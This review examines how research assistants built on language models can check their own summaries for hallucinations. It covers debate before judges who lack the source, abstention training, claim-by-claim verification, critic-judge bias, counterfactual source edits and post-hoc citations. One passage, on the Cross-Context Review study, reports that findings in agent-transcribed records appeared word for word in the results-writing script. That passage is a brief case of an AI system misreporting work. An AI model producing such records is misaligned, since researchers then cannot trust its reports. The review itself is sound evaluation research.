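How the assistant handles flagged claims matters as much as how good its critic is. If the assistant in the example deleted all the flagged claims instead of revising them, it would lose 47.5 correct claims, but only 20 of the remaining 922.5 claims would be wrong, an error rate of 2.2%. If it marked the flagged claims for the reader, it would lose none, but about three in five marks would be false alarms.

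### Debate over a text the judge cannot read

A second model can do the criticising, as in the debates that Stuhlmüller suggested for Elicit. In one common form of debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues tried this with three copies of GPT-3.5 on the mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0% after two rounds of debate, which took nine responses in total. A majority vote among nine independent answers was more accurate, at 88.2%.

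Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate for a different purpose, to help a judge who lacks information the debaters have. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, then argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or another model, picked an answer without seeing the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked a quote as verified only if it matched the text exactly.

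For comparison, the researchers also had a single model, the consultant, argue for one answer while the judge asked questions. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultant | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

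(The 89% comes from an earlier study of a broader set of the same questions, so people who read the story would probably have done better on Khan and colleagues' selection.)

Debate would address a weakness of exact quotes in the tavorine example. A consultant arguing for 11 mmHg can quote "systolic blood pressure fell by 11 mmHg" from the abstract and leave out that the figure comes from the pilot study. In a debate, the opponent can quote the sentence that begins "In the present trial", and the judge can see which figure answers the question.

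Debate also became more useful as the debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues had models generate up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges then chose the right answer more often after debates but less often after talking to a consultant. Persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. Choosing among several versions made debaters more persuasive than revising arguments in response to critiques did, which resembles Saunders and colleagues' result for summaries.

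These results transfer only partly to research assistants. Each question came with two answers, and all the careful readers in the original dataset had agreed on which was right. If an assistant reports 11 mmHg, there can be no debate until someone proposes 4, and if both sides defend wrong figures, the judge can't pick the right one. Many scientific questions also have no answer that all careful readers accept. The language model judge did far better when it could read the story, so an automatic checker should get the paper whenever it fits in the prompt. Debate seems most promising for people who have no time to read a long paper.

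### Training a model to check its own facts

Kamoi and colleagues found that training can teach models to correct themselves in a way that prompting does not, although most of the methods they reviewed needed large datasets. They also pointed to OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to recognise mistakes during its reasoning. Such models revise their work before answering. However, Fan and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination when they tested such models without search.

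Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check short factual answers from memory. Their method, VeriFY, teaches a model to go through a fixed series of steps before it replies. Suppose that the question is which city hosted the 1952 Summer Olympics (the example is invented):

1. The model gives a first answer, Oslo.
2. It asks a related question, such as which Games Oslo hosted.
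3. It answers that question separately: the 1952 Winter Olympics.
4. It answers the original question again with this in view: Helsinki.
5. It compares its two answers to the original question and finds that they disagree.
6. It replies that it does not know.

VeriFY treats disagreement between a model's first answer and its revised answer as a sign of uncertainty, so the model abstains instead of giving the revised answer. When the first answer is correct, as Helsinki is here, the model withholds a correct answer but doesn't replace it with a wrong one.

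The training examples contain wrong answers like "Oslo", and ordinary training would make the model more likely to repeat them. The researchers therefore left the wrong steps out of the training loss:

loss = −Σ log P(token | everything before it), summed only over tokens in steps without a false answer

The model still has "Oslo" in its context when it learns to write the later steps, but training never rewards it for producing "Oslo".

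Altinisik and colleagues trained eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on trivia questions and compared VeriFY with two other methods. Knowledge probing trains a model to refuse questions it previously got wrong, and self-consistency generates several answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows results for two of the models as percentages of questions. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the net score when a wrong answer loses one point and when it loses three.

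| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 55.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 | 57.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 62.7 | 40.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | VeriFY | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 64.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 | 65.1 | 35.5 |
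| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge probing | 70.2 | 9.5 | 20.3 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-consistency | 58.4 | 2.1 | 39.5 | 56.3 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VeriFY | 75.0 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 64.9 | 44.7 |

For Gemma, VeriFY has the best score at both penalties. It removed more than half of the wrong answers and lost fewer than three correct answers per 100 questions. For Llama, the result depends on the penalty. With a one-point penalty per error, the untrained model does as well as VeriFY, and with a three-point penalty, self-consistency is clearly better. The paper's abstract claims that VeriFY reduces hallucination by 9.7% to 53.3%, but for the two versions of the method that leave out false steps, the main trivia results for all eight models work out to reductions of roughly 32% to 76%. The abstract's range may include other tests.

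VeriFY needs no outside information when it answers, but its training relied on reference answers to identify the false steps and on a larger model to write the checking questions and compare the answers. The training also seems to teach a model the limits of its own knowledge rather than a general skill of checking. When Gemma-2-9B was trained on examples produced by a Qwen model, it almost never abstained.

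The method also worked less well on other question sets. On HotpotQA, the share of Gemma-2-9B's attempted answers that were correct rose from 44% to 56%, so nearly half were still wrong. All the tests used short questions with known answers, and none required a model to report what a document contained.

*Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, by Hu, Koppula and colleagues, proposes training a summarisation model on its own critiques and revisions. The aim is to avoid having to criticise every new summary or use a stronger model as a teacher. However, a model that confuses the pilot study with the main trial may "correct" 4 mmHg to 11, and training on that revision would reinforce the mistake.

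## Checking a summary one claim at a time

A model that has confused the pilot study with the main trial may repeat the mistake when it rereads its whole summary. It may do better when given the abstract and a single sentence, such as "Tavorine lowered systolic pressure by 11 mmHg more than placebo", and asked whether the abstract supports it. In a 2022 reply to Rosati, Stuhlmüller suggested breaking verification into smaller parts. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) tested the idea at Elicit. In this method, a model splits a summary into claims, checks each one separately, and revises the summary to fix the claims that failed.

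### From eight claims to one score

George and Stuhlmüller first tested whether the method detects hallucinations, using the summarisation part of the HaluEval benchmark. Each document in it comes with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle hallucination. The test has three steps:

1. A model lists all the claims in a summary.
2. A model gets the document and one claim, and judges whether the document supports it. For GPT-4, the researchers used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. ChatGPT did not reveal its probabilities, so they had it reason with quotes from the document and then answer yes or no, which they counted as 1 or 0.
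3. A program multiplies the scores of the n claims:

P(summary is correct) = P(claim 1 is correct) × P(claim 2 is correct) × … × P(claim n is correct)

A summary fails if this product is below a threshold. (The paper says "greater than", which must be a slip.)

Suppose a summary makes eight claims and each has a 0.95 probability of being correct. The product is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so the summary has about a one in three chance of containing an error even though each claim is reliable. Longer summaries also get lower scores, even when their claims are equally reliable. With a threshold of 0.7, a summary with six such claims passes at 0.74 and one with eight fails at 0.66.

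Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors are independent, an assumption George and Stuhlmüller made for simplicity. In practice, errors often share a cause. A model that mistakes the pilot study for the main trial may get the effect, the duration and the number of patients wrong together. Without the assumption, the chance that all eight claims are correct could be anywhere from 0.60, if no two errors occur together, to 0.95, if they always do. The product is near the low end of this range.

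The checker's mistakes can share a cause too. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, point out that a judge model's biases are not independent across the claims in one document. This dependence doesn't matter much for sorting summaries into good and bad, because developers can adjust the threshold. But an assistant shouldn't tell its user that all eight claims in a summary have a 66% chance of being correct, because that figure assumes the errors are independent. It is safer to report the expected number of errors, which is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 whether or not they are independent.

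The table shows how often each method classified a summary correctly. The test set had 4,000 items, and the first two ChatGPT figures come from HaluEval's developers.

| Model | Whole summary, direct answer | Whole summary, reasoning first | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.5% | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 75.5% | 76.2% |

Checking summaries one claim at a time raised ChatGPT's accuracy by ten points but GPT-4's by only 0.7, which could easily be chance. GPT-4's accuracy of 30.9% was worse than guessing, and George and Stuhlmüller suspected the cause was the prompt, which they had copied from HaluEval's developers.

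When asked to write out every claim and verify it within a single response, ChatGPT scored 63.3%, almost eight points less than when it checked the claims in separate calls. This is the paper's best evidence that using separate calls itself helps, at least for a weaker model, because listing the claims was not enough to match that score.

### Two hundred questions from Elicit's users

George and Stuhlmüller then took 200 anonymised searches from Elicit. For each one, a model received the question and the abstracts of eight papers and wrote a summary that cited a paper for each claim. To save computation, the researchers treated each sentence as one claim, checked only sentences with citations, and gave the checker only the abstracts that sentence cited. They counted the sentences that failed instead of multiplying probabilities.

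A sentence failed if the abstracts it cited did not support it, even if another paper would have. The checker skipped sentences without citations. Few sentences lacked one, but an uncited sentence can matter a lot. The paper's example summary opens with an uncited sentence that gives the overall answer to the user's question, which is that creatine may improve cognition.

The checker wrote a critique of each sentence that failed. The model then revised its summary using all the critiques at once, with instructions to change nothing else. The table shows the estimated number of hallucinations per summary, which is two-thirds of the number the checker reported, and the share of summaries in which it reported at least one.

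| Model | Hallucinations before | After | Summaries with a reported hallucination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 63% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 | 54% | 42% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 83% | 72% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 | 87% | 82% |

Revision lowered the estimate for every model, by 45% for GPT-4 and 39% for Claude 2. The paper does not report the length of the summaries before or after revision. A model can lower its count by deleting a sentence or writing less, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving out useful content.

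When GPT-4 criticised its whole summary at once and then revised it, the number of reported hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13, an increase of 37%. The starting value of 1.55 doesn't match GPT-4's 0.84 in the table because it is an unadjusted count with GPT-4 as the only judge. The table's figure is an average over two judges, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, reduced by a third. (That Claude 2's adjusted estimate is also 1.55 is a coincidence.)

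The average for GPT-4 also seems to contain a small mistake. The paper gives it as 1.26 before adjustment, but the two judges' counts in the appendix, 1.55 and 0.84, average 1.20. Averaging 1.55 with 0.97, the count for ChatGPT's summaries, gives exactly 1.26. The share of summaries with a reported hallucination shows the same mix-up. With the right numbers, GPT-4's adjusted starting value would be 0.80 instead of 0.84, which doesn't change the conclusion.

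### Why criticising the whole summary did worse

Elicit's own paper on the method, *Factored Verification*, gives two reasons why checking claims separately should work better. A single claim is easier to verify than a whole summary. The method also leaves a summary unchanged if it finds no errors, so the model has no chance to "correct" true statements.

The whole-summary critique also had an unhelpful prompt, which called for "a VERY harsh long and detailed piece of feedback" and so presupposed that the summary was bad. Huang and colleagues had found that a prompt of this kind caused much of the harm when GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers. For the claim-by-claim check, Elicit asked only for a critique and a verdict on whether the abstract supported the claim.

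Checking claims one at a time and harshly critiquing the whole summary differed in the size of the task, the tone of the prompt, the number of abstracts the critic had to read, and whether summaries without errors were revised. The first method worked better, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from checking claims one at a time. A fairer comparison would use a neutral prompt for the whole summary and revise it only if the critic found an error.

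### The same model as critic and judge

After a revision, George and Stuhlmüller measured the remaining hallucinations with the same kind of check that had guided the revision. If GPT-4 wrongly flags a sentence, the revision will remove the flagged content, and GPT-4 will then count one fewer hallucination even though the sentence never contained one. The paper's appendix reports results for different combinations of critic and judge, which makes it possible to test for this effect. The counts are unadjusted, and the last column is calculated from them.

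| Summary by | Critic | Judge | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 0.51 | −67% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.37 | −56% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −49% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.66 | −32% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 1.19 | −23% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.85 | −12% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.98 | +10% |

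When one model was both critic and judge, reported hallucinations fell by 32% to 67%. When the critic and judge were different models, results ranged from a 23% fall to a 10% rise. Much of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from using the same model for both roles.

Each model rated revisions of ChatGPT's summaries higher when they were based on its own critiques. GPT-4's critiques did better when GPT-4 judged (0.45 against 0.98), and ChatGPT's did better when ChatGPT judged (0.66 against 0.85). Elicit concludes that critiques work better with stronger models, but if GPT-4 were simply the better critic, its critiques should have done better with both judges.

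The figures for Claude may be more trustworthy because ChatGPT judged them, although the paper doesn't state which model wrote the critiques. For GPT-4, two of the three results behind the estimate of 0.46 come from a model judging revisions it had guided.

### A hundred claims checked by hand

George and Stuhlmüller inspected about 100 of the claims GPT-4 had judged. They agreed with all of its "supported" verdicts but only 66% of its "unsupported" verdicts, so they reduced all the reported counts by a third.

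The adjustment allows for false alarms but assumes that the checker missed nothing, which is doubtful. According to Elicit, people initially missed over half of the real hallucinations in the sample and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. When GPT-4 passes a claim, it raises no objection to alert a reader to an error. The perfect agreement on supported claims may therefore mean only that GPT-4 and the researchers missed the same errors. The researchers may also have accepted some objections that were persuasive but wrong, in which case fewer than 66% of the objections were right.

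Applying the same correction to every result is also questionable. The 66% describes GPT-4's verdicts, but the researchers also used it for the Claude models, which ChatGPT had judged, and for revised summaries. If a revision fixes real errors and leaves false alarms in place, fewer than two-thirds of the remaining objections will be correct, and the estimate of remaining hallucinations will be too high.

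Hiring people to check more claims would not easily solve this. When Elicit gave the task to non-expert contractors, their agreement on unsupported claims was only 38%.

### The errors it found

Many of the errors were so subtle that George and Stuhlmüller thought they would have missed them without GPT-4's critiques. They list four kinds, shown here with invented examples about tavorine:

| Error | Example |
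|---|---|
| Citing two papers for a claim that only one supports | "Two trials found that tavorine lowered blood pressure", when one of them measured only weight |
| Slightly exaggerating a finding | "Tavorine greatly lowered blood pressure", when the fall was 4 mmHg |
| Confusing a study's purpose with its outcome | "The trial found that tavorine prevents strokes", when the abstract says only that the trial investigated this |
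| Linking two separate findings | "Tavorine lowered blood pressure by reducing weight", when the abstract reports both changes but no connection |

The paper includes a real example of a summary that confused a study's purpose with its outcome. The summary stated that family doctors in a British scheme had obtained shorter hospital waiting times for their patients. The cited abstract said only that the study examined whether they had. The study's full text may well report a result, so the claim could be true and still count as a hallucination.

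Another critique in the paper is more debatable. One abstract reported that immigration had reduced waiting times, and the summary added that policies affecting the population can therefore influence waiting times indirectly. GPT-4 marked this addition as unsupported, though it wrote that the inference might be reasonable. Disagreement over such inferences could explain some of the verdicts the researchers rejected.

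### Answering the check questions without the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method, developed at Meta at about the same time. A model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, one question would be where she was born (the correct answer is Chicago). Unlike Elicit's method, this one gives the model no document, so it must answer from memory.

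The researchers had Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, answer the questions with and without its draft in view, because a model may repeat an error in the draft, such as a wrong birthplace. When the model was asked to list people, only 17% of the names in its first drafts were correct. After revision, 29% were correct if it wrote the questions and answers with the draft in view, and 36% if it answered without the draft.

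Most of this improvement came from deleting names. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list on average, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. For someone who needs a complete list of trials, that loss outweighs the gain.

The percentage of supported facts in biographies, measured with FActScore, also rose, from 55.9 to 60.8 when the model answered the questions with the draft in view and to 63.7 when it answered each question separately without the draft. Adding a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft before revising helped more than hiding the draft had, raising the score to 71.4.

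The method works because a model can answer a question correctly even when its draft got the same fact wrong. The model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. But it can't correct what it doesn't know, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers. A research assistant can avoid this by answering the questions from the paper it is summarizing. For example, a model asked how much tavorine lowered blood pressure compared with placebo has a fresh chance to find the 4 mmHg figure if it sees the abstract but not the draft.

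Later experiments give some support for hiding the draft. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) inserted the same error into a conversation either as the user's or as the model's own. Fourteen open models, none of them reasoning models, often corrected the user's error but left the identical error alone when it appeared to be theirs. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could correct such errors but usually didn't without that prompt.

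This blind spot probably doesn't explain Elicit's results. Elicit's claim-by-claim prompt attributes each claim to the cited papers, which should help, but its prompt for criticising the whole summary didn't attribute the summary to the model either.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a simpler form of separation, in which a model reviews a finished text in a new session with no record of writing it. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of objections that were correct. Review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for one review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in the original session. Only the difference between the new session and the second review was statistically significant.

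An earlier version of the paper also claimed that a fresh session was better than a single ordinary review. Song withdrew that claim after rechecking the records, which an AI agent had transcribed. In one run, 92% of the reviewer's supposed findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so Song could not confirm that the reviewer had produced them. Without that run, the advantage was no longer significant. A clean context alone does not make a model a good reviewer, since even the fresh sessions found only 27% of the planted errors.

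### How finely to split

For its users' questions, Elicit treated each whole sentence as one claim, whereas *FActScore* splits text into single facts. Whether finer splitting helps depends on the checker and the evidence it gets.

*MiniCheck* (2024) tested fact-checking models on whole claims and on the same claims split into smaller facts, usually two to four. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4, had mixed effects on smaller specialised checkers, and required two to four times as much computation. The paper advises against splitting claims until it clearly improves accuracy. The small effect on GPT-4 is consistent with its gain of only 0.7 points on HaluEval.

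Splitting a claim into parts helps more if each part comes with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised a standard accuracy score by about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on a dataset of rumours when each part had matching evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset the score fell by about 0.07. Elicit's choice to show the checker only the cited abstracts is therefore sensible if the citations are right.

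Leaving claims whole is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model checking a multi-part statement as one unit tends to approve all of it on evidence for only part. Take the sentence "In a 12-week trial of 240 adults, tavorine lowered systolic pressure by 11 mmHg more than placebo." The abstract supports everything except the 11, and a careless checker might approve the sentence anyway. Elicit tried to prevent this by prompting the model to answer "No" if a claim was only partially supported.

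Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also omit the link between them, which needs checking too. "Tavorine lowered blood pressure by reducing weight" contains two facts that the abstract may support separately. If the list of claims includes only the fall in blood pressure and the weight loss, both will pass, and the invented causal link will go unchecked.

However finely one splits a summary, its claims can't reveal what it leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured this by giving judge models a reference answer and a second answer that was either complete or covered only half of it. GPT-4.1's accuracy shows the effect well:

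| What GPT-4.1 did | Overall accuracy | Incomplete answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | 56.5% | 16% |
| Judged the answer as a whole | 72.0% | 46.5% |
| Split the reference into claims and looked for each in the answer | 93.3% | 87% |

(The 46.5% is calculated from Zhang's other figures.)

The test favours splitting the reference, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by removing half of the reference. Also, the prompt for judging the whole answer mentioned completeness, while the main prompt for splitting the answer did not. On another test, where wrong answers repeated common misconceptions, splitting the answer did at least as well as judging it whole. This is perhaps because going through the claims helps a judge notice contradictions.

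Every sentence in a research assistant's summary of three tavorine trials can pass even if the summary leaves out the trial that found no effect. To catch the omission, the checker also has to list the main findings in the abstracts and look for each of them in the summary.

### Using a different model as the checker

Elicit's results suggest that the critic and the judge should be different models. The critic could also differ from the writer. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested this on 100 hard mathematics problems with numerical answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Several reviewers then judged the same solutions without the answer key. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once.

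| Reviewer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini flagged far more of its own errors than gpt-oss-20b did, but it also rejected a third of its correct answers. This did little harm only because Gemini kept most of those answers when it revised. The three correct answers it changed all became wrong. A reviewer that flags fewer answers but is nearly always right when it does seems more useful.

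The improvement with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but its advantage over Gemini's self-review was not (p = 0.238). About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which may have made it look more cautious than it is. Mathematics has no source document to consult, so a reviewer that has the right abstract might not need to be a different model.

A comparison closer to a research assistant's work did not show any advantage for separate verification. For *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) built VerifyAgent, a system that searches for papers on a research hypothesis and lists claims about it. One copy of a model, the Advocate, looks for evidence supporting the claims, and another, the Skeptic, looks for weaknesses, without either seeing the other's arguments. A third copy, the Arbitrator, decides which claims to accept, and every supported claim must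 come with an exact 120-character quotation from an abstract.

Eze compared VerifyAgent with a single critic that reviewed the claims in one pass, using 40 hypotheses about language models. The hallucination rate was 21.7% for VerifyAgent and 25.9% for the single critic. Only 38 VerifyAgent runs and 34 single-critic runs gave usable results, so this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.613). Based on the published standard errors, VerifyAgent's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points lower to 12 points higher than the single critic's. An experiment would need roughly 1,100 runs of each system to have a good chance of confirming a four-point difference.

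The measurement is also weak. Small automatic models compared each claim with its snippet, and no person checked the results. For both systems, the entailment classifier gave an average probability of only 34% that a snippet supported its claim. Eze attributes this to claims that summarise broad conclusions, which a short snippet can hardly establish. A 120-character snippet could not hold both the sentence that gives tavorine's effect and the one that shows what "it" refers to.

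VerifyAgent also had little chance to improve its claims through repeated checking. It is designed to ask the researcher questions and continue if the answers change its conclusions. In the experiment, every question got an automatic reply that no further information was available, and VerifyAgent stopped after one round in 36 of the 40 runs. All the roles also used the same model, DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, so the experiment did not test whether a checker from another developer would have caught more errors.

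## Changing the source or the claim to see what follows

Suppose an assistant reports that tavorine lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo, and cites the abstract. A checker can confirm that the abstract supports the claim, but can't tell whether the assistant read the figure there or remembered it from another paper and happened to be right. To find out, the checker has to change the abstract and run the assistant again.

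Rosati suggested counterfactual outputs as a check in 2022 without specifying what should change. Researchers use the word for at least three procedures:

| What changes | Tavorine example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the source | Replace 4 mmHg with 9 mmHg and ask again | Whether the answer follows the source |
| Which passages the model gets | Delete the cited sentence | Whether the claim depended on the citation |
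| The claim | Ask about 4, 9 and 11 mmHg in turn | Whether the model can tell a true claim from similar false ones |

An assistant can do well on one of these tests and still be wrong. If it takes 11 mmHg from the sentence about the pilot study, its answer will change whenever that sentence changes, even though it is using the wrong part of the source.

### Replacing the answer in the source

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

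A program made such replacements for questions whose answers were people, places, organisations, dates or numbers. It usually picked another answer of the same type from the same dataset. The main model was T5, which the researchers had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They counted only questions that it had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured how often it stuck to the original answer:

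memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If T5 gives the original answer 15 times, the substitute 45 times and something else 40 times, the ratio is 15/60, or 25%. The ratio excludes the 40 other answers, and such answers were common in the experiment. A T5 trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. In a sample of 40 "other" answers from the experiment, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage.

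As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data and treated the substitute as the correct answer. The table shows percentages before and after this change.

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio before | After | Correct on unaltered passages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| New, but the answer occurs in the training data | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
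| New, and so is the answer | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| From another dataset (NewsQA) | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

The remedy worked very well on this measure and also made the model more accurate on unfamiliar questions. Even before the remedy, T5 hardly ever answered from memory when the answer was new. This result, published last month, is mildly reassuring.

Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory. On questions whose answers occurred in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Current models are much larger, but developers also train them to follow instructions such as "use only this passage", so the trend may not hold for them.

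A low ratio doesn't always mean that a model relies on its source. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio isn't very informative when the model may never have learned a question's original answer.

Some of the failures also came from the edits themselves. Human raters found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. Even when the researchers replaced a name with another name for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", T5 gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. A test that changes 4 to 9 in the tavorine abstract should therefore also try changing "4" to "four", to find out how much of the effect comes from the editing itself.

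The new value must also be plausible. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Keeping the original answer may be the best response when the altered passage no longer makes sense.

### Masking the evidence for a word

Instead of replacing evidence, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, hid it. Their metric, CoCo, works in four steps:

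1. A program picks the key words in a summary, such as its nouns and verbs.
2. It masks the parts of the source that are relevant to those words.
3. A separate summarising model goes through the finished summary and gives the probability of each key word, once with the full source and once with the masked one.
4. The program averages the drops in probability over the n key words:

CoCo = (1/n) × Σ [P(word | source, summary so far) − P(word | masked source, summary so far)]

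Suppose a model summarizes an abstract as "Tavorine lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo." The probability of "4" is 0.80 with the whole abstract and 0.10 with the evidence masked. This drop of 0.70 suggests that the figure came from the text. If the probability of "placebo" falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, the model would have written it anyway, since so many drug trials have a placebo group. The average drop for these two words is 0.36.

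The abstract does mention a placebo, so the low score for that word is a false alarm. The opposite mistake, a high score for an error, is worse. If the summary had 11 instead of 4, masking the sentence about the pilot study might lower the probability of "11" from 0.30 to 0.02. The wrong figure would get a clearly positive score because it does depend on the source.

In the paper's example, an article reports that Tiger Woods practised at Augusta National on Monday, and the summary calls him "the American". CoCo gives "Monday" a score of 0.63, "Augusta" 0.41 and "American" 0.03. Woods is American, but the article doesn't mention it, so CoCo has correctly identified the word as an extrinsic hallucination.

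Xie and colleagues compared CoCo with other metrics by how well each correlated with human ratings of faithfulness:

| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail (235 summaries) | XSum (239) | SummEval (1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| QAGS | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Best of all the other metrics | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| CoCo, masking whole sentences | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

CoCo did best on all three sets, but its correlation of 0.24 on XSum accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. Its lead on the first set is also doubtful, because Xie and colleagues got only 0.31 from QAGS on the same 235 summaries for which Wang and colleagues had reported 0.55. If the higher figure is right, CoCo's lead over QAGS nearly disappears.

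The amount of masked text made a modest difference. On the first set, the correlation was 0.56 when the program masked only single words, which the model could often guess from the rest of the sentence, and 0.55 when it masked the whole document.

Xie and colleagues used a separate scoring model because a model might score its own summary too highly. This also lets CoCo score text from commercial models that don't expose their probabilities. But the score then describes what the scoring model needed to predict a word, so it can't show where the model that wrote the summary got that word. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries* (2023) builds a similar comparison into summary generation by running a counterfactual summariser alongside the ordinary one.

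### Citations added after the fact

If someone asks for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from memory, find a retrieved page that mentions Berlin, and cite it. A reader would find nothing wrong with the citation. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. In their terms, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause it. (This "citation faithfulness" is different from the faithfulness of a summary, which requires only support.)

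Whether a cited document influenced the answer matters because a model that answers from memory is right only while its memory is accurate. When a new trial overturns an old result, the model's citations will look just as good to a reader who doesn't open them. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the causal influence of cited documents as a critical assumption that nobody has verified.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. It received real Google queries with five Wikipedia passages each. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had written and cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it onto the end of a different document. Then they ran the model again to see whether it would cite that document for the phrase. In 63% to 70% of cases, the model wrote the same phrase again. Among these, it cited the doctored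 document as follows:

| Document that received the phrase | Cited for it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 12% is the clearest evidence of matching words without regard to content, because adding two words to the end of a random document doesn't make it support a claim. The higher rates are harder to interpret, because a page about penguins with "Emperor penguin" added to the end is a poor citation but still on topic.

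The 57% is how often the model cited the inserted text under the most favourable conditions. It does not estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. The experiment also never removed the passage the model had originally cited, and it covered only one model. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that inserting text might itself change how the model arrives at its answer.

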